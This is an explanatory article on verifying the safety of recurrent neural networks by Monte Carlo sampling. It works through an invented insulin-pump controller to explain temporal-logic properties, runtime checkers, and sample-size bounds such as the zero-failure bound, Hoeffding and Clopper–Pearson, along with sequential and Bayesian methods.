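# Safety verification of recurrent neural networks by Monte Carlo methods: what can be guaranteed

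## Recurrent networks, safety properties and three kinds of guarantee

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs depending on what came before it. Verifying that such a network is safe means establishing that its outputs meet a stated condition, such as a limit on a dose of medicine, over the input sequences it may receive. In Monte Carlo verification, engineers run the network on many randomly drawn sequences, count those on which the condition fails, and infer how often it fails in general. The method requires only that the network can be run, but its results are statements about frequency and carry a margin of doubt that a mathematical proof would not have.

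### How the network carries its past

The simplest recurrent network follows one formula at every step:

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, and h_t is the hidden state, a vector that stores information from earlier inputs. Training sets the weight matrices W_x and W_h and the bias vector b, which stay the same at every step. The function σ is nonlinear and acts on each component separately. A final linear layer turns the hidden state into an output, y_t = W_y h_t + b_y.

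*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. Every weight is 1, the biases are 0, the hidden state starts at 0, and σ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For the input sequence 1, 2, the first step gives h_1 = ReLU(1 + 0) = 1 and the second gives h_2 = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3, so the output is 3.

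Now let each input be off by up to 1 in either direction, so that the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 1 and 3. Then h_1 lies between 0 and 2, and h_2 between 1 and 5. If the condition is that the final output must be positive, this calculation proves that the condition holds for all of the infinitely many input pairs in the range, without running the network on any of them.

The same toy example shows why an error in a recurrent network can cause a failure much later. Suppose the first input arrives as 2 instead of 1 and every later input is correct. The hidden state is then too high by 1 at the second step, and at every later step as long as the inputs keep it positive, because W_h = 1 carries the old value forward unchanged. With W_h = 0.99 the error shrinks slowly, and about 6% of it is left after 287 further steps. With W_h = 1.01 it grows to more than 17 times its original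 size over the same number of steps. A controller that acts when some quantity crosses a threshold may behave normally for hours with a slightly wrong hidden state, until an ordinary input brings the quantity near the threshold and the old error pushes it across. Someone who checked only the inputs around the failure would find nothing wrong with them.

Practical networks mostly use more elaborate cells, usually the LSTM (long short-term memory) or the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. In a GRU, one gate, z_t, blends the old value with a new one: h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t−1) + z_t c_t, where c_t is a candidate value computed from the current input and the previous hidden state. While z_t stays near 0, the old value passes through almost unchanged, possibly for hundreds of steps. An LSTM keeps a second vector,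 the cell state, with separate gates for erasing it, writing to it and letting it influence the output. For verification, both vectors count as the hidden state. Designers introduced gates so that networks could retain information over long delays, but gated networks can retain errors for just as long.

If the number of steps is fixed at a horizon T, the recurrence can be unrolled by writing out T copies of the cell in a row, each feeding its hidden state to the next. The result is a feed-forward network that takes the whole sequence as one input. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this equivalence to build a verification procedure for ReLU networks on runs of bounded length. The procedure is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it is false, and complete, meaning that given enough time it always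 reaches a decision. However, according to Marzari and Marchesini, the time this strategy takes grows exponentially with the horizon.

Verification is harder without a bound on the length of the run. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the property is trivial (true of all such networks or of none). This result still allows proofs about a particular network or about runs of a fixed length.

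Recurrent networks remain common in systems that must act on incomplete information. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and often sees only part of its surroundings. Marzari and Marchesini describe recurrent networks as widely used for this case. In one of their test tasks, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and observes only the cells next to its own, so it has to keep the rest of the map in its hidden state. State-space models, a newer family of sequence models that some developers build into language models, also carry a fixed-size state from one input to the next, so the same question arises about what effect an old input can still have.

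### A running example: an insulin pump

This example and all its numbers are invented. A small recurrent network controls an insulin pump. Every five minutes it reads a glucose sensor, which returns a whole number between 40 and 400 milligrams per decilitre, and sets the insulin dose for the next five minutes. The network's hidden state is a vector of 16 numbers. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so more of it is dangerous when glucose is already low. The safety property is that the controller must not raise the dose after three consecutive low readings (below 70).

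One run is a simulated day of 288 glucose readings and the 288 doses that the network sets in response. A simulated patient has to supply the readings because each dose affects later ones. The hidden state starts every run at the same value, which is a simplification because a real pump would carry its hidden state over from the previous day.

Unrolled over the day, the network has 288 × 16 = 4,608 hidden units. There are 361²⁸⁸ possible sequences of readings, or roughly 10⁷³⁶. Most are physically unrealistic, such as those in which glucose jumps from 40 to 400 and back in ten minutes, but any plausible restriction would still leave too many for a computer to check one by one.

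### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose the engineers finish their work and announce that the controller is safe. They might mean any of these:

- No permitted run violates the property.
- The violation probability p is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.
- Testing found no violation.

The claim that no permitted run violates the property covers every sequence in a set the engineers have specified, such as all days on which consecutive readings differ by no more than a stated amount. The claim does not depend on how likely each day is, so a single permitted day with a forbidden rise refutes it. The interval calculation for the toy network was a proof of this kind. A patient whose pump came with such a proof could conclude that the forbidden rise will never happen, provided that the readings stay inside the permitted set and the pump's software computes the same function as the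 network in the proof.

The bound on p depends on the probability distribution over days, because p is the chance that a day drawn from it contains a violation. If ε = 0.001 and the distribution matches real use, one patient should expect a violation on at most one day in a thousand, or about one every 2.7 years. With 10,000 pumps in use, the manufacturer should expect up to ten of them to have a violation on an average day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does. The bound is also an average over patients, so it would hold even if one patient in a thousand had a violation every day and the others never had one. Bounding that patient's risk would require runs drawn from days like theirs.

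The confidence 1 − δ is a property of the procedure, not of the pump. With δ = 0.05, if the engineers repeated the entire exercise many times with fresh random days, their claim would be true in at least 95% of the repetitions. This does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of being safe. A tool can also report 95% confidence when its method is right less often than that. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a statistical procedure sound only if it reaches its stated confidence whatever the true probability is (the word has a different meaning when applied to a verifier). They found that many existing tools do not meet this standard, often because they compute their intervals from the central limit theorem, an approximation that can fail at finite sample sizes.

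The conclusions a user can draw from tests that found no violation depend on how the tests were chosen and run. Suppose a network completes 10,000 simulated days without a forbidden rise. If the engineers composed the days by hand, or reused the days on which they had trained the network, nothing follows about p. The same is true if they found violations, retrained the network until those disappeared and then reran the same 10,000 days, because they have fitted the network to the test. But if they fixed the number of days in advance, drew each one independently from a stated distribution and left the network unchanged throughout, the result gives an upper limit on p. This limit, called the zero-failure bound, depends on the number of runs and the confidence demanded.

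Sampling cannot prove that violations are impossible, no matter how many samples pass. A network could fail on exactly one possible day and still pass every random test. A proof that covers every permitted run does imply that p is 0 for any distribution that draws only permitted runs. Sampling can also disprove the universal claim, because a single sampled day that is permitted and contains a forbidden rise makes the claim false. The engineers can then replay the recorded sequence step by step to look for the cause.

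### Where the statistical approach comes from

Model checking automatically checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a property written as a logical formula. For systems that behave randomly, the formula usually sets a threshold on a probability, such as "a message arrives without error with probability at least 0.99". *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) distinguishes two ways to check such a formula. The numerical method computes the probability from the model, exactly or by successive approximation. The statistical method simulates the system a finite number of times and tests whether the results support the formula.

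Budde and colleagues trace the statistical approach to two papers. In the first, *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons treated verification as a decision between two hypotheses, that the probability lies above the threshold or that it lies below. Their procedure simulates until the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough, so it takes longer when the probability is close to the threshold. They acknowledged that sampling cannot guarantee a correct answer, but they could guarantee that the chances of rejecting a true property and of accepting a false one stay within limits the user sets beforehand. They had to accept either answer in a narrow band around the threshold, because no finite sample can separate probabilities that lie arbitrarily close together.

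Their procedure requires only that someone can generate sample runs of the system, so it can also be applied to recurrent networks, which are hard to analyse but easy to run.

Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability itself instead of testing it against a threshold. The user chooses an allowed error ε and a confidence 1 − δ, and these alone determine the number of runs in advance, which Younes and Simmons could not predict. The paper compares the method with PRISM, a numerical model checker, on a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table compete for shared forks. With ten philosophers, PRISM took 12 seconds and sampling took 125. With 25 philosophers, the model had about 10^24 states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while sampling took under nine. From 30 philosophers on, PRISM ran out of memory, while the sampling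 tool, which stores one run at a time, handled up to 100. The sampled answers, unlike PRISM's, carried an allowed error of 0.01. PRISM now has its own sampling mode, and the manual page for it, *Statistical Model Checking*, recommends the technique particularly for very large models on which normal model checking is infeasible.

Hérault and colleagues also had to deal with the length of a run, so they limited themselves to formulas that, once true on the first k steps, stay true however the run continues. "The pump has made a forbidden rise" is such a formula, but the absence of a rise doesn't qualify because a controller can be safe for 288 steps and fail on the 289th. The violation probability for a week is therefore at least as large as that for its first day. If every day of the week resembled the simulated days, including the hidden state at the start, a daily bound of ε would give a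 weekly bound of 7ε. That condition would need separate evidence for a pump that never resets its hidden state.

Motivated by medical and automotive systems, Vengertsev and Sherman (2020) applied the sampling approach to recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*. They tested it on two networks and distinguished properties of single states from temporal properties, which concern the order of events along a run. Sampling usually had to explore only a small fraction of the network's model for state properties, but it needed up to 20% of the computations for temporal properties, which the networks also satisfied less well. The pump's rule about three consecutive readings is a temporal property.

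Marzari and Marchesini sample hidden states instead of whole sequences. They fix a situation, such as a position on the grid, draw hidden states, and keep those that a learned classifier labels feasible, meaning that some real history of inputs could produce them. They then estimate the share of feasible hidden states in which the agent would choose a forbidden action. This share averaged about 1% on a 4 × 4 grid and about 13% on an 8 × 8 grid, a difference that would not show up in the output of a verifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe". But these are percentages of hidden states, in which a rare history can count for as much as a common one, so a result of 1% would not mean that the pump breaks its rule on one day in a hundred.

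## Writing a property so that a single run can be judged

To count violations, engineers need a test that takes one finished run and returns either "violated" or "not violated". The pump's rule, that the controller must not raise the dose after three consecutive low readings, is still too ambiguous for this. One programmer might start comparing doses at the third low reading and another at the reading after it. They might also disagree about whether a fourth low reading extends the ban.

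Suppose the engineers settle these questions as follows. Let x_t be the reading at step t and y_t the dose the network sets in response. A run violates the property if, at some step t, the readings x_(t−2), x_(t−1) and x_t are all below 70 and y_t is greater than y_(t−1). The ban on raising the dose therefore starts at the third consecutive low reading and lasts until a reading of 70 or more. Anyone who applies this test to the same recorded day gets the same verdict.

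Mangal, Nori and Orso hypothesize in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that correctness properties of neural networks need to be probabilistic to capture correctness in practice. A probabilistic property can still use a yes-or-no test for each run. In the pump example, the rule is exact, and only the choice of days is random.

### State properties and temporal properties

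A checker can judge a state property, such as "the dose is at most 2 units", one step at a time, because each step passes or fails regardless of earlier steps. The pump's rule is a temporal property because a rise in the dose at a reading of 65 is forbidden only if the two readings before it were also low.

Even for a state property, the engineers have to decide whether to count steps or runs. Suppose the dose exceeds 2 units at 0.1% of all steps. If these failures occur independently of one another, about 25% of 288-step days contain at least one. If they all occur on days when every dose is too high, only 0.1% of days contain one. The violation probability p refers to runs, so a run counts as violating if it contains at least one failure.

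### Temporal logic on finite runs

Engineers often write temporal properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The original version describes endless sequences. A variant called LTLf describes sequences that stop, such as a day of 288 steps. Four operators are enough here:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
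- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

Write "low" for a reading below 70 and "raised" for a dose higher than the previous one. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the pump's property is

G ¬(low ∧ X low ∧ X X (low ∧ raised))

In words, the dose is never raised at a step where the reading is low and the two readings before it were also low. LTLf treats X φ as false at the last step of a run, because there is no next step. If a day ends after two low readings, the missing third reading therefore cannot cause a violation.

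LTLf cannot express every rule that a simple program can check. For example, it cannot express "the pump runs a self-test at every second step, whatever it does at the steps in between", which a program can check by tracking whether the current step is odd or even. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that LTLf is less expressive than it might appear and propose a richer logic that requires essentially no extra computation.

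### The automaton that checks the pump

Checking the pump formula requires very little memory, so a program does not need to go back over the whole day at every step. It can use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads a sequence. Four states are enough for the pump. State 0 means that the latest reading was not low, state 1 that exactly one low reading has just occurred, and state 2 that at least two have occurred in a row. The fourth state is "violated". The checker starts in state 0 and stores the previous dose so it can tell whether the new one is higher.

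| Current state | Reading of 70 or more | Low reading, dose not raised | Low reading, dose raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

With readings of 74, 68, 66, 65, 64 and doses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, the checker moves through states 0, 1, 2 and 2 in the first four steps. At the fifth step it moves to "violated", because the reading is the fourth low one in a row and the dose has risen from 0.3 to 0.4.

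The engineers build this automaton from the rule, and it reads only the network's inputs and outputs. *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples* is about a different kind of automaton, which researchers derive from a trained network to imitate its behaviour.

The checker also lets engineers treat a temporal property as a state property. Engineers may not be able to tell from a hidden state alone whether the last two readings were low, which is an obstacle for methods that sample hidden states, such as Marzari and Marchesini's. If they combine the hidden state with the checker's memory, they can use the pair and the next reading to decide whether the next step breaks the rule. They would then have to make sure that some real history produces both parts of the pair together. For example, a hidden state that only a day of high readings can produce never occurs while the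 checker is in state 2.

### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Once the checker reaches "violated", it stays there whatever happens later. A finite run can therefore refute a claim that something never happens, which is a safety property in the technical sense. A liveness property requires that something good happens at some point, such as "after a low reading, glucose eventually returns to 70 or more". If glucose is still low when the simulated day ends, it might recover five minutes later, so the run neither confirms nor refutes the property.

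A liveness property of a system that runs forever needs a proof. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* describes a method that proves both safety and liveness properties, using neural networks to represent an inductive invariant and a ranking function. An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A ranking function is a quantity that keeps falling until the awaited event occurs and cannot fall forever.

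LTLf does give a verdict on "eventually", but only by treating the end of the run as the deadline. In an example from *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022), reviewers must eventually have evaluated all their submissions, and the last time point becomes their deadline. Over an endless run, G F normal means that glucose returns to the normal range again and again. Over a finite run, it is true exactly when the last reading is normal, so a patient whose glucose was low all day would pass if it recovered at the final reading.

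The engineers can avoid this by writing the deadline into the property, so that every low reading must be followed within 12 steps (one hour) by a reading of 70 or more. A finite run can refute this property. They must also decide how to treat low readings at steps 277 to 288, whose deadlines fall after the end of the day. They could simulate another 12 steps, or apply the rule only to low readings up to step 276. Either is reasonable if they choose before they see the results.

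### Vengertsev and Sherman's experiment

Vengertsev and Sherman tested sampling on two networks, both next-character models. Such a model reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character from its hidden state (*Character-level Recurrent Neural Networks in Practice*, 2018).

They modelled the behaviour of each network as a labelled transition system, which is a set of states connected by labelled arrows. For a next-character model, the states can be the hidden states and the labels can be the characters, so reading "the" means following the arrows for t, h and e. They defined predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a state, and used them to write state safety properties and, with LTL, temporal ones. An invented example of a state property is "the most likely next character has a probability of at least 0.5", and one of a temporal property is "the model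 never predicts the same character four times in a row".

On the study's poster, Vengertsev and Sherman conclude that the satisfaction rates of both models were "not sufficient to be considered safe". That verdict depends on the required rate, which should be far higher for an insulin pump than for a text generator. The rates for temporal properties may be lower because a property that covers more steps has more opportunities to fail, rather than because the networks handled the order of events badly. If a condition holds at 95% of steps, independently from step to step, it holds at ten steps in a row only about 60% of the time.

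Checking temporal properties required up to 20% of the model's computations, but that percentage is hard to apply to other networks because the allowed error and the confidence determine the sample size, whatever the size of the space. In one case worked out by Marzari and Marchesini, about 20,700 queries are enough to estimate the share of violating hidden states to within 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Their hidden states are vectors of continuous numbers, so there are infinitely many, and any finite sample is 0% of the total.

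Strings of letters show the same thing on a small scale. There are 17,576 three-letter strings from a 26-letter alphabet, so 10,000 random draws amount to 57% of them. There are almost 12 million five-letter strings, and 10,000 draws amount to less than 0.1%. If the draws are independent and the violation probability is the same, the two estimates are equally precise. If the engineers never draw the same string twice, the share has a modest effect, and covering 20% of a finite space reduces the typical error by about 11%. Covering 20% of the pump's roughly 10⁷³⁶ sequences would be impossible, and a precise estimate doesn't require it.

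The difference between the two kinds of property may still be real. To reach a given margin of error, an estimate of a rate near 80% needs about 16 times as many independent samples as an estimate of a rate near 99%, because the results vary more from sample to sample. The networks satisfied the temporal properties less often, which could explain part of the extra computation. In that case, checking temporal properties would require heavy computation only when a network often breaks them.

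### Pre-conditions and post-conditions

The pump formula used words such as "low" and "raised", which somebody had to define separately. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu et al., 2024) extends LTLf so that the numbers appear in the formula itself. In this extension, x stands for the input or output vector at the current step, and X x for the one at the next step. Users can add these vectors, multiply them by matrices and compare the results. For a sequence of doses, X x > x means that the next dose is higher than the current one.

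For a fixed run length, every formula in this language translates into a finite combination of linear inequalities. "Eventually" becomes an "or" over the remaining steps, and "always" becomes an "and". The pump's rule becomes 286 conditions, one for each step at which a third low reading could occur. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one could write the inequalities directly, but they consider temporal logic more intuitive and concise.

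They write a verification task as a triple, (φ{N}ψ)_k, where N is the network, k is the length of the sequences, φ is a pre-condition on the inputs and ψ is a post-condition on the outputs. To express robustness against sensor noise, φ could require every reading to be within 5 of the corresponding reading on a recorded day, and ψ could require every dose to be within 0.1 units of that day's dose.

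The pump's rule is harder to write in this format because it relates doses to readings. The engineers could write 286 triples, each with a pre-condition that three particular readings are low and a post-condition that the dose does not rise at the third. Or they could add a second output that copies the reading, so that a single post-condition can refer to both readings and doses. Either way, the readings are free inputs, so the triple also covers sequences that no patient would produce in response to those doses.

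For each triple, Liang and colleagues ask whether every output sequence from a permitted input satisfies ψ (the qualitative question) and how often ψ holds (the quantitative question). They consider the quantitative question arguably far more useful. Their tool combines geometric calculation with Monte Carlo sampling, which fits a second hypothesis of Mangal and colleagues, that checking probabilistic properties will require both symbolic methods and sampling.

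Liang and colleagues, however, define "how often" as the volume of the possible outputs that satisfy ψ, divided by the volume of all possible outputs. This can be very different from the share of runs that satisfy ψ. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and the output y = x + 9·ReLU(x − 0.9). As x goes from 0 to 0.9, so does y, but over the last tenth of the inputs y rises from 0.9 to 1.9. If ψ is "y is at most 0.9", then 90% of uniformly drawn inputs satisfy it, but only 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the output range does. The volume ratio would equal the probability of satisfying ψ if the outputs were spread evenly over their range. To estimate the share of days with a violation, the engineers have to draw input sequences and count the violations.

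### Errors in the specification

A larger sample does not correct a mistake in the property. Suppose a programmer makes the checker return to state 0 after every third low reading. In an hour with 12 low readings, the correct checker tests the ten doses from the third reading onwards. The faulty one tests only those at the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth, so it would miss the violation in the five-step example above. A million runs would give the engineers a very precise estimate of how often the faulty checker reports a violation, rather than how often one occurs.

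The checker is small enough to test completely. At each step, its next state depends on whether the reading is low and whether the dose has risen, which gives four combinations. There are 5,460 sequences of one to six steps, and a program can quickly compare the checker's result with the formula's on all of them. Any faulty checker with four states or fewer will differ from the formula on at least one of these sequences.

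Engineers can make a different mistake when they move a formula between tools. In the logic of Liang and colleagues, x takes the value 0 after the end of the sequence, whereas ordinary LTLf treats any "next" formula as false at the last step. Suppose the engineers want a pre-condition that excludes days with three low readings in a row, and write G ¬(x < 70 ∧ X x < 70 ∧ X X x < 70). In Liang and colleagues' logic, this formula also excludes a day whose only low reading is the last one, because the two zeros after it count as low.

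A run can also pass because the situation the rule covers never arises. If a simulated patient has three consecutive low readings on only 2% of days, about 9,800 of 10,000 days satisfy the rule whatever the network does. The result is still valid for p over that distribution, but only about 200 days show how the controller behaves when glucose stays low. The checker should therefore record how many days reach a third consecutive low reading.

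The property must also specify the initial hidden state. In the toy network with weights of 1, the inputs 1, 2 gave an output of 3 from an initial hidden state of 0, but would give 8 from an initial hidden state of 5. Liang and colleagues fix the initial memory at zero as part of their definition of a network, so their triples apply to a pump that has just been switched on. The checker also has an initial state, and if it restarts at midnight, it will miss a violation consisting of two low readings before midnight and a third one after.

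Resets of the hidden state within a run are harder to notice. Common deep-learning libraries start each call from a hidden state of zero unless the programmer passes in the old one. If the test program splits the day into eight calls of 36 steps and doesn't pass the state between them, the hidden state never carries information from more than three hours of readings. An error in the hidden state that grows by 1% per step would reach 17 times its original size over a full day, but only 1.4 times within a three-hour call. The pump could therefore pass every simulated day and still fail in use if its own software keeps the hidden state from one reading to the next.

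## How many runs a given guarantee needs

The number of runs needed depends on the tolerance ε, the confidence 1 − δ and the number of violations observed. The formulas below assume that the runs are independent draws from one stated distribution.

### When no run violates the property

Suppose that p is greater than ε, so the pump is worse than the engineers want to claim. A random day is free of violations with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε, so n independent days are all clean with a probability below (1 − ε)^n. If the engineers claim "p is at most ε" only after n clean days, they are wrong only when a bad pump happens to produce n clean days. To keep the chance of this at or below δ, they choose n so that

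(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound, n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε), which for small ε is very close to ln(1/δ)/ε. For the pump, ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 1% require 46,050 clean days, or about 126 years of simulated use. No method can limit the chance of a false claim to 1% with fewer clean days, because a pump with p just above 10⁻⁴ would pass a shorter test more than 1% of the time.

Reducing ε takes many more runs than reducing δ. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten, so at δ = 1%, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million only triples the number. But δ can never reach 0, because a die that shows the same face a million times in a row could still be fair, as Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?*.

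At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so n runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tests a system that uses language models to translate written requirements into an engineering notation. All 604 test cases succeeded, so the 95% limit is about 3/604, or just under 0.5%, which matches the paper's exact calculation.

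Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, train controllers for simulated robots and test them with ε and δ both at 1%. For their humanoid robot, the test supports the claim that it falls in at most 1% of randomly drawn scenarios, with 99% confidence. They overstate this result when they write that the controller guarantees that the robot never falls, whatever its initial state.

### Hoeffding's inequality and its cost

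Many engineers take their sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies however many violations occur. Let p̂ be the share of runs with a violation. For every p,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the allowed error in the estimate. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to test recurrent networks on random strings of letters. With ε and δ both at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the formula requires about 16.6 million strings. The test stops at the first violation, so a network passes only if none of the sampled strings violates the property. For a network that passes, the zero-failure bound gives the same limit on p with about 15,200 strings.

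The difference probably affected their results. They limited every check to ten minutes, and plain sampling tested 286,063 strings in 92 seconds on average. At that speed, the 16.6 million strings that Hoeffding's formula requires would take about an hour and a half, and the 15,200 needed for the zero-failure bound would take five seconds. Sampling found no violation in 16 of the 138 cases, and those checks probably ran out of time before reaching the first number, although they had long passed the second.

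*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the earlier version of the paper, swaps ε and δ in the formula. This did not affect the experiments, because they used the same value for both. But someone who wanted ε = 0.1% and δ = 5% would run 1,520 tests instead of 1.84 million, and even if all of them passed, they would support an upper limit of only about 0.2% on the error rate. The later version corrects the algorithm but not the proof. An easy check is to halve ε, which should quadruple the sample size but barely changes it if ε and δ are swapped.

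Hoeffding's inequality requires so many runs because it has to hold for every p, including p = 0.5, and ignores how much less the observed share varies when violations are rare. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems for regulators, relies on the inequality and calls it "notoriously conservative". The paper warns that developers who cannot certify a model might retrain or abandon it even though it is safe enough.

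Hoeffding's inequality has the advantage of covering the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1, such as the share of the day that a patient spends with low glucose, and not only yes-or-no results. Budde and colleagues advise against using it for probabilities. Estimating an unknown probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's formula, but never more than 9,701 with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they recommend.

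### When some runs violate the property

If the engineers find three violations in 46,050 days, their best estimate of p is 3/46,050, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. A higher p could have produced the same count by luck. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for k violations in n runs is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

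With k = 0 the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = δ, which is the zero-failure bound again. The solution is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which statistical software can compute. Engineers who also want a lower limit use δ/2 for each limit, which raises the upper limit slightly.

| Violations found | 99% upper limit on p after 46,050 days | Days needed for an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ |
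|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 |
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 66,400 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 84,100 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,500 |

The last column applies only if the engineers choose the row before they start. Allowing a few violations makes the test less likely to reject a good controller. A pump with p = 5 × 10⁻⁵ is twice as safe as required, yet it has only a 10% chance of completing 46,050 days without a violation. To have a 90% chance, it would need a p of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

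*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to plan a test when the true failure probability is probably about half the limit. It uses power analysis, which accounts for both the chance that a good system fails the test and the chance that a bad one passes. Suppose the pump's engineers want a controller with p = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to pass 90% of the time and one with p = 10⁻⁴ to pass at most 1% of the time. They need about 393,000 days and can allow up to 25 violations.

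### Looking at the results as they arrive

Engineers whose simulations run for weeks will want to check the results before they finish. Under the zero-failure plan, this is harmless as long as any violation fails the test, because the pump must still complete all 46,050 days to pass. The error rate rises only if an early check can lead to a pass, and there are two standard ways to correct for this.

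One is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons applied to verification. The engineers choose a value of p to reject, say 10⁻⁴, and a lower one to accept, say 2 × 10⁻⁵. After each day they calculate how many times more probable the results so far would be under the higher value than under the lower one. This ratio starts at 1, falls slightly after each clean day, and is multiplied by 5 after each violation. They accept the pump if the ratio falls to 1/100 and reject it if the ratio rises to 100. A pump with p = 10⁻⁴ then has at most a 1% chance of acceptance, and one with p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ has at most a 1% chance of rejection.

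If no violation occurs, the engineers accept the pump after about 57,600 days. Each violation adds about 20,100 days to the wait, and if three occur within the first 2,700 days, the engineers reject the pump immediately. The test gives a verdict but no interval for p, and either verdict is acceptable when p is between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) describes both this test and a plan with a fixed number of runs. With either method, the engineers could allow more wrong rejections in order to accept fewer dangerous pumps.

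The other way is to compute a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval for p after every run. If the engineers fix the number of runs beforehand, an ordinary 99% interval contains p with at least 99% probability. With a 99% confidence sequence, the probability that all the intervals contain p is at least 99%, however long the sequence continues. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) expresses this by moving "for all t" inside the probability statement. The engineers can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and use the latest interval.

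*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) builds a confidence sequence for the probability p as a counterpart to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The method starts with a guess about p in the form of a Beta distribution and updates it after every observation. For each candidate value q, it compares how probable the results were under the evolving guess and under q, and discards q once the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever discarding the true value is at most δ.

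If no violation occurs and the initial guess is Beta(1, b), the engineers can rule out q as soon as (1 − q)^n × (b + n)/b is less than δ. With b = 1, which treats all values of p as equally likely, they need about 166,000 days without a violation to bring the limit down to 10⁻⁴. With b = 50,000, a guess centred on about 2 × 10⁻⁵, they need about 53,300 days, which is 16% more than with a fixed plan. The intervals are still valid if the guess is bad, but they are wider.

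The engineers could also decide in advance when to look and divide δ among the looks, but how low the upper limit can go depends on how they divide it. If they look every 1,000 days and give half of δ to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on, the limit never falls below 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, however many clean days they add. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the looks are evenly spaced and the shares shrink exponentially. If the shares instead shrink in proportion to 1/i², where i is the number of the look, the limit reaches 10⁻⁴ after 152,000 clean days.

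*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) discusses how to convert a confidence sequence into a sequential test and back. The confidence sequence is more useful when the engineers have not settled on a limit or expect to disagree about it later, because the same intervals work for every possible limit.

### The Bayesian version

None of these methods gives the probability that this pump has a p below 10⁻⁴. A Bayesian calculation does, but the engineers first have to choose a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about p before the test. With a uniform prior, which makes all values of p between 0 and 1 equally probable, the probability that p exceeds ε after n clean runs is (1 − ε)^(n+1), so 46,049 clean days make it 99% probable that p is at most 10⁻⁴. After k violations in n runs, p follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and its upper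 limit equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for k violations in n + 1 runs.

The numbers are almost the same as before, but the Bayesian statement gives the probability that the pump's failure rate is below the limit, which is what a patient would want to know. That probability depends on the prior, so a regulator who rejects the engineers' prior has no reason to accept their 99%. The uniform prior assigns a 50% chance to the pump breaking its rule on more than half of all days, which few engineers would believe about a controller they had just trained. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common default, about 33,200 clean days are enough.

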